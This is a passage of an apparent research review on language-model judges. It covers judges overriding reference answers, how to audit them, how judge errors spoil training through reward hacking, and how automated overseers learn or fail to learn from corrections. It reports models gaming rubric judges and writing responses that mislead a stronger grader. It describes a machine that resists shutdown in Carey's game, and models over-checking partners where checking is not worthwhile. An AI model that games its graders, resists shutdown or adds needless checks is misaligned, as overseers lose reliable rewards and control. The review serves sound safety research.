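Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which come from three companies, passed 14.0%, 30.3% and 47.1% of the answers that matched the swapped reference, when they should have passed them all. Any two of these judges include GPT-4o or Llama, so a majority vote of the three could pass at most 14.0 + 30.3 = 44.3% of these answers, fewer than Qwen passes alone. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would pass about 21%.

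Repeated votes by a single judge have the same limitation. Voting only reduced GPT-4o's gap on SciQ random swaps from 66.2 to 65.4 points. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging several runs removes random variation but leaves any error that recurs in every run.

Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence that the panel is right. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that the rubric affected the judges' agreement with each other more than their agreement with the human standard. A shared rubric can therefore make judges look more reliable than they are.

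A panel of five also costs roughly five times as much as one judge, and a good rubric may make it unnecessary. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores when the rubric contained the official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less.

### Fine-tuning on conflict items

Lee and colleagues propose fine-tuning judges on cases where the right verdict requires following the reference over the judge's own beliefs. No published trial appears to have tested this. The training data would be easy to produce, because the right verdict depends only on whether the candidate answer matches the reference. If each question has its original reference, one swapped reference, and a candidate answer matching each, 1,000 questions give 4,000 labeled cases.

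This training could teach the judge to follow any reference, however wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted many false entries in the internet standards test even without it. A sensible training set would also include cases where the judge should report a faulty reference, and the prompt would have to let it do so.

Developers have trained specialized judges for ordinary grading, such as *CompassVerifier* (2025), which checks answers and can provide training rewards. Ordinary grading data contain few cases where the reference contradicts the judge's beliefs, so we can't assume that a specialized judge follows the reference in those cases.

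The most closely related trial concerns self-preference. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three other models to decide which summary was better. Fine-tuning the judge on examples of biased and correct votes corrected 49% of the biased votes and overturned about 10% of the correct ones.

A prompt that reminded the judge of the bias corrected none of the biased votes. (The paper also lists this prompt as overturning 88% and 100% of two groups of correct votes. These are probably the shares it left unchanged, since a prompt that moved no biased votes is unlikely to have reversed nearly all the correct ones.)

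### Steering a judge's activations

Barzdukas and colleagues also tried steering, which changes a model's behavior without retraining it. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separates biased from unbiased votes, and added it while the model judged. The table shows what this would do to 100 votes of each kind, based on results for directions they derived with authorship hidden.

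| Method | Biased votes corrected | Correct votes for the other summary overturned | Correct votes for its own summary overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 8 | 11 |
| Steering by average difference | 97 | 23 | 87 |
| Steering by optimization | 97 | 50 | 47 |

Steering by average difference reversed nearly all the judge's votes for its own text, whether or not they were right. It seems to have made the judge vote against its own text rather than judge quality better. With equal numbers of correct and biased votes, steering would fix 97 biased votes but overturn 110 correct ones, while fine-tuning would fix 49 and overturn 19.

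Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, steer models between supplied text and parametric knowledge. They start with questions that a model answers correctly alone but wrongly after a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." They average the activations with and without the false statement, and call the difference between the averages v. While the model reads a new prompt, they change its activations h at one layer to

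h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model toward its own knowledge, and a negative α pushes it toward the supplied text.

Steering four small models toward the text raised the share of answers that followed the passage by 6 to 19 percentage points on questions with altered passages. The largest increase was for Qwen3-8B, from 36.7% to 56.0%. Steering in the same direction raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by only 1 to 4 points, so there is little sign that it would make a judge follow a rubric.

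Steering toward the text also lowered accuracy where there was no conflict. On questions that the model had always answered correctly without a passage, accuracy fell to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. If a judge showed the same effects on 10,000 grading cases, 200 of them conflict items, then even with the largest gain and the smallest loss it would get about 39 more conflict items right and about 810 more ordinary cases wrong. The loss in grading might be smaller, since an ordinary case includes a reference that agrees with the judge. But nobody has tested this method on judges, and it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Like contrastive decoding, it also favors the supplied text even when the text is wrong.

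### Auditing a judge

A judge can have high overall accuracy even if it fails completely on conflict items. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o was right 49.8% of the time and GPT-5 95.3%. The table shows the overall accuracy each model would have on tests with different shares of such items.

| Share of conflict items | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
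| 20% | 88.8% | 97.1% |

GPT-4o looks like the better judge as long as conflicts make up less than about 1.9% of the test, although it does no better than a coin toss on them. An audit therefore has to create conflict items and report accuracy on them separately:

1. Choose about 200 questions from the judge's real workload and check their references by hand. Ask the judge each question without the reference and record its answer, which shows where a swap will contradict its prior.
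2. Swap each reference for a plausible wrong answer, and for some questions also use an answer that belongs to a different question. Grade a candidate that matches each reference against both references, with the prompt that the judge will use in practice.
3. Report the pass rate for each pairing. Failing matching answers calls for matching by program, but passing contradicting answers requires a firmer instruction or a different judge.
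4. For rubrics, reverse criteria by putting "does not" in front of the whole requirement, so that the right verdict has to change. If the rubric has a numbered scale, reverse the numbers too. Run the unchanged version twice to see how much verdicts vary anyway.
5. Test for deference by including some references that are wrong and telling the judge that it may report a conflict. Count how many it reports, and how often it complains about references that are right.

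*SGHA* (2026), a system that proposes research problems, included a small check that its five judges applied the rubric in the intended direction. Before scoring began, each judge graded examples that ranged from vague ideas to well-formed problem statements.

If a judge gets 90% of the conflict items right, the margin of error is about 13 points with 20 items and about 4 points with 200. Grading four pairings for each of 200 questions takes 800 verdicts, which would cost about 64 cents at the price Feng and colleagues give for a reference-based judge. Most of the expense is the time people spend checking the references and the swaps.

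## What overriding judges do to training from AI feedback

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, an override can teach the trained model the judge's mistake. No published study appears to have trained a model on a judge known to override correct references, but Zhu and Kang (2026) ran a similar experiment in which they replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that a model had given. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that this lowered accuracy in mathematics by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

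### From verdict to training signal

In preference learning, the judge compares answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early example. A language model chose the better of two answers according to a written principle, such as avoiding harm, and its choices trained a second model that supplied the reward.

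Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method today, does without the second model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimizes

−log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]),

where p is an answer's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability before training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l. If the judge picks the wrong answer, w and l trade places, and the same formula makes the worse answer more likely.

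In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and the judge gives each one a reward. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the question is which country has the most people, and the reference answer has been updated to "India", but the judge still believes it is China. The model being trained answers "India" once and "China" three times.

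| Judge | Reward for "India" | Reward for "China" | Advantage of "India" | Advantage of "China" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Follows its prior | 0 | 1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Fails both (strict) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes both (lenient) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a judge is so strict or lenient that it gives every answer to a question the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. If the judge instead follows its own prior belief over the reference answer, it rewards the wrong answer and trains the model to give it.

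DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, popularized rewards for matching a reference answer. A simple program can often check for a match, but it may reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report that such programs recognized 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. Developers therefore have a reason to use a language model as the judge, but it may override the reference answer.

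For open-ended tasks, many developers now use rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for naming side effects and 2 for not inventing sources. A response that gives the wrong dose but meets the other two criteria earns a reward of 5/10 = 0.5. If the judge believes the wrong dose is correct and marks the dose criterion as met, the reward rises to 1.

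### The reward gap

Suppose a judge pays 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". It passes a share p of the answers that match the supplied reference and a share q of those that contradict it. The average rewards then differ by p − q. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the judge's accuracy is (p + 1 − q)/2, so

reward gap = p − q = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The accuracies Lee and colleagues measured with random swaps on SciQ give a gap of about 0 for GPT-4o (49.8% accuracy), −0.28 for Llama-3.3-70B (36.2%) and +0.91 for GPT-5 (95.3%). GPT-4o's rewards would be almost unrelated to whether an answer matched the reference, and Llama's would tend to be higher for answers that contradicted it.

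The gap is Youden's J, which is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. Rad and colleagues (2026) predicted that, when errors are random, learning slows in proportion to the drop in J, stops when J is zero and goes backward when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation matched this prediction.

These gaps are only an illustration, because the swapped references were false, so Llama's negative gap would push a model toward the truth. Overriding does harm when the reference is right and the judge firmly believes a wrong answer, as in the India and China example. Such cases may be uncommon, since judges usually follow a reference that contradicts their weaker beliefs.

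Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved models, while training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made them worse. If 5% of the questions were conflict items and Llama-3.3-70B graded them as it graded the swapped SciQ questions, its overall accuracy would still be about 93%, so it would look safe to train with. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, so accurate grading on the other questions would not correct the rewards on the conflict items.

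### Why more samples don't correct the error

More samples average out random errors but make consistent errors more certain to affect training. Suppose a judge passes 30% of the right answers to a question and 58% of the wrong ones. With ten answers of each kind, the right answers have about a 6% chance of earning more total reward than the wrong ones. With a hundred of each, that chance is practically zero.

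A model can still improve when its rewards are consistently wrong on some questions. When Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. The Qwen result may also understate the harm of faulty rewards, because in another experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, while other model families gained little or got worse.

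Reversed rewards also differ from overrides because they credit every wrong answer, so they don't favor any particular mistake. An overriding judge credits only the wrong answer it believes. Zhu and Kang's references also each credited a single wrong answer, so their experiment is the better guide. It probably understates the harm slightly, because 16.4% of the answers they had collected as wrong were actually right.

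Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separated wrong rejections from wrong acceptances. They trained small models on decimal sums while a checker made mistakes that the researchers had built in. Random errors mostly just delayed learning, as did rejecting right answers in a certain format. Consistent wrong acceptances did lasting damage:

- When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled.
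- When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing code and inventing its output. Gupta and Joshi give their final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, which depended on whether the model could find the mistake and repeat it. This evidence suggests that a strict judge that wrongly fails answers mainly slows training, while a judge that accepts a particular kind of wrong answer is more dangerous. But these triggers worked on every question. A judge's false belief about one fact doesn't give the model such a general shortcut, so it should usually do narrower damage.

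### Training on judges that misapply a rubric

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using judges with known preferences outside the rubric. They had Qwen3.5-27B score responses by a rubric, then added 0.5 to the score if a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself.

| Model | HealthBench | Instruction following |
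|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Trained without a bonus | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

The two columns come from separate training runs on different data. The bonus left the model worse than it was before training. Another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the winners, did not show the damage. The model trained on instruction following with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without it.

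Models showed no sign of exploiting the bonus in two of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, and in the instruction-following run, self-praise took hold only after 478 training steps. Models tended to find a feature sooner if it already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. A judge's hidden preference could therefore go unnoticed in a short trial run but still spoil a longer one.

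Mahmoud and colleagues found similar damage without adding a bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric marks from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120B, then had three frontier models mark the same responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

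The weaker judge's errors also affected results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The model trained on its marks peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained on gpt-oss-120B's marks kept improving. Most of the errors look like loose reading rather than overrides. The judges gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the exact claim.

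A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric, though. On 78.4% of prompts, judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Giving the judge a rubric isn't enough to protect training either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120B as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Rubrics raised an untrained Qwen3-14B judge's agreement with that standard from 0.42 to 0.61, but once the judge was fine-tuned, they raised it only from 0.88 to 0.90. Models trained on the fine-tuned judge still learned to earn high rewards from it while their scores from gpt-oss-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Models trained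 on judges that reasoned before scoring did score well with gpt-oss-120B, but they did so by writing responses that misled it.

### Training with a reference in the judge's prompt

The best evidence that references can improve AI feedback comes from *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a study from February 2026. It covers open-ended instructions, where a good answer may differ from the reference. The researchers wrote two prompts for comparing a pair of answers:

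- RefEval presents the reference as an example of a good, factually correct answer. The judge uses it to check facts and quality, but still decides which answer follows the instruction better.
- RefMatch tells the judge to pick the answer that is closer to the reference in meaning and style.

Eleven open-weight judges compared answers from five datasets. With GPT-4o's answers as references, they agreed with human choices 79.1% of the time using RefEval and 77.7% using RefMatch. Agreement was 73.7% with the researchers' prompt that had no reference. It was only 74.0% and 74.8% with two older prompts that included the reference but gave less guidance on how to use it.

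Weaker judges gained the most accuracy. Compared with the researchers' reference-free prompt, RefEval raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 77.5%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, RefMatch lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 84.6%, while RefEval raised it slightly, to 87.6%. Close matching seems to make a strong judge rely less on its own good judgment when several answers are acceptable.

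The researchers then used RefEval for training. They first trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions. Each model then wrote five new answers per instruction and compared all ten possible pairs, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. The model's best and worst answers to each instruction became a training pair for DPO. The table shows scores on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

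| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, with a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

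Adding references to the judge's prompt raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points. The smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. With references, the models did about as well as they did with ArmoRM, an existing reward model trained on preference data. But imitating the references accounts for much more of the improvement. Of Llama's 48.1-point rise on AlpacaEval, 28.9 points came from imitation, 13.6 from judging without references and 5.6 from adding them to the judge's prompt.

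Weaker references, written by GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3, also helped. Adding them to the judge's prompt raised Llama's scores by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. These gains differ so much that the size of the benefit is hard to estimate.

Language models judged both benchmarks, so some of the gains may reflect preferences the judges share. The researchers also trained no models with RefMatch and didn't create conflicts between the references and the judges' beliefs. Their results show that references can make a small judge's feedback more useful, but not that the judge would follow a reference that contradicted a firm belief.

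Reference answers can also help earlier, when the rubrics are written. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without them.

### When a model trains on its own verdicts

Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference could create a feedback loop in which a model gets better at earning its own approval as judge without getting better at the task. They cite earlier work for this concern and didn't test it in training. The effect may be small if a judge adds the same bonus to all of its own answers, because GRPO subtracts the bonus with the group average, and in DPO both answers in a pair get it. A judge's mistaken belief doesn't cancel out, because it raises the reward only for answers that share the mistake.

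Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question in 60% of its attempts and the right answer in 40%. As judge, it passes each answer at the same rate it gives that answer, then trains on the answers that passed. The wrong answer's share rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69% after one round and 96% after three. If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have reached 96% instead, because each round strengthens whichever answer is already more common.

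A correct reference can reverse the process if the judge follows it often enough. Let s be the wrong answer's share, and suppose the judge follows the reference a fraction f of the time and otherwise judges as before. The wrong answer loses ground when

f > (2s − 1) / (2s).

The judge has to follow the reference only 17% of the time if s is 60%, but 47% of the time if s is 95%. Judges override references most when their beliefs are strong, so they may be least likely to follow the reference on the questions where they have to follow it most often.

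Training by majority vote can improve a model or make it worse. The model answers each question many times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, with no outside reference. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, a small set of competition problems. On larger training sets, such methods eventually collapsed. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Across three models, training lost 21.6% of the problems and gained only 0.7%, yet average accuracy stayed level or rose.

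A small amount of outside checking prevented much of this damage. When the proof checker Lean had to confirm the majority answer, three models scored about as well as they did with true answers (35.40 versus 35.56 in one comparison). In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not if they picked them at random.

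## What the findings imply for overseers meant to learn from contrary evidence

An automated overseer should revise its view of what is correct, or of what people want, when people, tools or records contradict it. Suppose an overseer stops a coding agent from deleting a folder because it believes the folder holds customer data. The operator replies that the folder holds test files, and a file listing confirms this. The overseer should then allow the deletion and be less sure in future that folders with similar names hold customer data.

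When a judge grades a single item, the Bayesian rule for resolving a conflict with the reference takes the reliability of both as given. An overseer handles a long series of cases, often with the same people and tools, so it also has to learn how far to trust each of them. If it bases that trust on its own beliefs, it can come to distrust the sources that could correct a false belief.

### Trust based on agreement

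An overseer can count how often each source has been right and wrong, then use a Beta distribution to estimate how often the source is right. In Beta(a, b), a is the number of right answers and b the number of wrong ones, and the mean is a/(a + b). A source that starts at Beta(9, 1) therefore has a mean trust of 0.90.

The source now contradicts the overseer on ten questions and is right every time. The result depends on how the overseer scores those contradictions.

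| Scoring of the ten contradictions | Tally | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts as the source's error | Beta(9, 11) | 0.45 |
| None counts until someone checks it | Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 |
| Each counts by its checked outcome | Beta(19, 1) | 0.95 |

An overseer that scores sources by agreement with its own beliefs has halved its trust in one that made no mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, this can be worse than ignoring the source. Once trust falls below 0.50, at the ninth contradiction, the overseer treats each report as evidence for the opposite answer, so each correction makes it more confident in its mistake. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) describes this reversal in simulated groups, where it helped keep opposing camps apart.

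Putting all the blame on the source is crude. A Bayesian overseer would divide it according to how sure it was. If it is 99% sure of its answer and its trust in the source is 0.90, the probability that the source is right is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8%.

Dividing the blame this way hardly helps if the overseer is equally sure about all ten questions, because its trust still falls to about 0.45. But if it is only 80% sure, the same formula gives 69%, and the overseer accepts the first correction. The loop therefore depends on overconfidence, since an overseer that was right 99% of the time when it was 99% sure would almost never be wrong ten times in a row.

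Judging sources by agreement also rewards the wrong ones in the long run. Suppose the overseer is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. A source that is always right agrees with it 80% of the time, so trust in that source settles at 0.80. A copy of the overseer always agrees with it, so trust in the copy approaches 1.00, although the copy is right only 80% of the time. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), a study of how people use advice, also points out that judging advisers by agreement overrates those who share one's errors. Strong models tend to make similar mistakes, so an overseer could easily overrate another model.

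Some evidence suggests that language models do base trust on agreement. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) asked the model gpt-5.6-luna for its opinion on topics such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. They also asked how likely another agent's judgment was to be sound, both before and after showing the model a statement from that agent. In 86% of 712 cases, trust moved in the direction predicted by a theory in which agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it. These topics have no answer key, so the model had little besides agreement on which to base its trust. The experiment doesn't show that the model would still rely on agreement if it could see who had been right.

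### Outcomes that the overseer doesn't decide

The loop breaks when something other than the overseer determines who was right, such as a test run of the code or a reviewer who hasn't seen the overseer's verdict. A few checks are enough if the overseer leaves unchecked disagreements out of its tally. Checking three of the ten contradictions would give Beta(12, 1), a mean trust of 0.92. The overseer shouldn't choose which cases to check, because it might pick the ones where it expects to be right.

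People also seem to need to see correct answers to judge how much to rely on a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on a model's advice to its actual reliability when they learned the correct answers, but showed no significant adjustment without that feedback. A human supervisor who only reads an overseer's verdicts may therefore be slow to notice when those verdicts are wrong.

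*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which the model decides whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. Each scenario states the costs and how the partner behaves, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

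Several of the weaker models responded to the evidence but chose more protection than was worthwhile. In 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 checked anyway in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, a test cost 0.30 and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046. The study shows that a model can learn whom to rely on when it sees outcomes and knows the rules. But the feedback never depended on the model's own beliefs, so the self-sealing loop could not start.

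Von Sydow and colleagues raise a philosophical objection to relying on outcomes. The method treats the final observation as certain, but someone could ask how we know it is right, and then question that answer in the same way. In practice, the check can be imperfect as long as its errors are unrelated to the overseer's. If the check is right 95% of the time, the score for the source that is always right would settle at 0.95, and the score for the overseer's copy at 0.77 (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05). Scoring by agreement had ranked the copy higher.

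### Corrections that look like noise

An overseer that learns what people want needs a model of how their behavior relates to their wishes. If that model is wrong, the overseer may mistake a person's correction for an error. Researchers have studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions. A model is misspecified if it excludes the true explanation.

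In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about it but procrastinates until the last day. One learning system assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. An optimal person would do the task on the first day or not at all, so after six days of delay the system is very confident that she doesn't care.

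Then Alice finishes the task. This should refute the system's conclusion that she doesn't care, but the system treats all her actions as very noisy behavior. Its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began, so it has learned almost nothing from nine days of watching her. A second system, which also allows for people who give too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

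An overseer could make the same mistake with corrections. If it assumes that reviewers apply one simple rule when their rule has exceptions, it may attribute the exceptions to carelessness.

Good predictions may not reveal that a system is wrong about what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. More data doesn't always help. They also consider Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well, but he may not value it.

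The Alice example is a small simulation with only a few hypotheses, and adding the right one solves the problem. A language model has read a lot about procrastination and doesn't choose from a fixed list of explanations, so the result applies to it only by analogy. Still, a developer can't be sure that the language model's implicit model of people is accurate enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals.

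In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks whether a machine would obey an order to stop in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a setting where it tries to help a person whose goals it has to infer. Earlier theorems showed that a machine unsure of those goals has reason to accept correction, because an order is evidence about them. The theorems assume that the machine interprets the order correctly.

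In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus.

| | Safe action | Risky action if θ = 0 | Risky action if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty machine | 1 | 2 | 54 |

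The faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. The case with θ = 1 and a faulty machine occurs 5% of the time and results in a loss of 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Even with the best orders, the expected value is −1.05. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Hard-coding obedience to the button helps. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

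The game shows that uncertainty about goals doesn't guarantee that a machine will accept correction. It can't show how often real systems would have such a fault, since Carey chose both the fault and the payoffs. A language-model overseer also has no written reward formula in which a sign could be wrong. Neither limitation affects the recommendation that an overseer that must stop when told to should do so whether or not it is persuaded.

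A system could also check whether its model of people is adequate. Carey discusses a proposal in which a machine obeys for a trial period and then acts on its own judgment only if it predicted the person's orders well. The test fails if the machine can't distinguish two actions. It might treat "delete" and "archive" as the same, predict every order perfectly and later delete what it should archive. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) similarly argues that if a system can no longer represent a concept such as consent, corrections about that concept look like noise or isolated exceptions.

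*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested another check on a robot arm. The robot estimated how well its hypotheses explained a person's push and learned less from pushes it couldn't explain. This protects it from drawing a false lesson, but it also learns the least from the most surprising corrections. An overseer that can't explain a correction should ask what it meant. The robot could also mistake an error in its model for slight noise in the push if the model explained the push fairly well.

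Even a correct model may learn little from one correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that this happens when the same action makes sense under more than one goal. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to two goals, and people choose at random among their best actions. If a person's action is the only best one under the first goal but one of two best ones under the second, the probability of the first goal rises from 50% to only 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

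### Tests of how models revise their beliefs

If a forecaster at 70% expects to reach 75% after thinking longer, the forecast should already be 75%. A well-calibrated Bayesian's current belief therefore doesn't predict the direction of the next change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a test for language models. They fit a line to many questions:

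change in belief = constant + M × starting belief.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1 and a belief of 50% does not change, a belief of 70% rises to 72% after one step of reasoning and to about 82% after five.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of system prompt. GPT-4o also rated the belief expressed at each step of the models' reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject.

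| Subject | Average Martingale Score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of events | 0.037 |
| Decisions on scientific papers | 0.086 |
| Contested opinions from an online forum | 0.103 |

A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 with no system prompt.

A positive score isn't always a fault, because a model that starts out too cautious should become more confident. But in forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, so initial caution probably doesn't explain the whole effect. He et al. acknowledge that they didn't establish this link for decisions on papers. They also measured how models respond to their own reasoning, not to new evidence from outside, and none of the models is recent. The results suggest that an overseer shouldn't treat its growing confidence as a sign that it is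 right, but we can't infer from them how it would respond to a correction.

Models can also give an outside source too much weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) added hints to four-option questions and stated how accurate the source was. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r/(1 − r). At 25% accuracy the multiplier is 1, so the hint should have no effect, and at zero the hint should rule the suggested answer out. But Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B became more likely to choose the suggested answer even when told the source's accuracy was 25% or zero. Both models are very small, and larger ones may do better.

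Debate is a systematic way to present a judge with contrary evidence. Two strong models argue for different answers, and a weaker model or a person decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy.

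In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded judges' answers before and after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each question had two possible answers.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
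| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The contrast in these figures is also less sharp than the title suggests. About half of the people began with a false belief about the topic, so they had many errors to correct, while the models were already right about 85% of the time. Even after the debates, people were far less accurate than either model. When the researchers induced false beliefs in models, debate still brought no comparable gain in most settings. But an induced belief may be easier or harder to change than one a model learned in training.

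Disagreement among judges didn't always help either. In panels of similar models, a lone correct judge gave up its answer more often than a lone incorrect judge corrected itself. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

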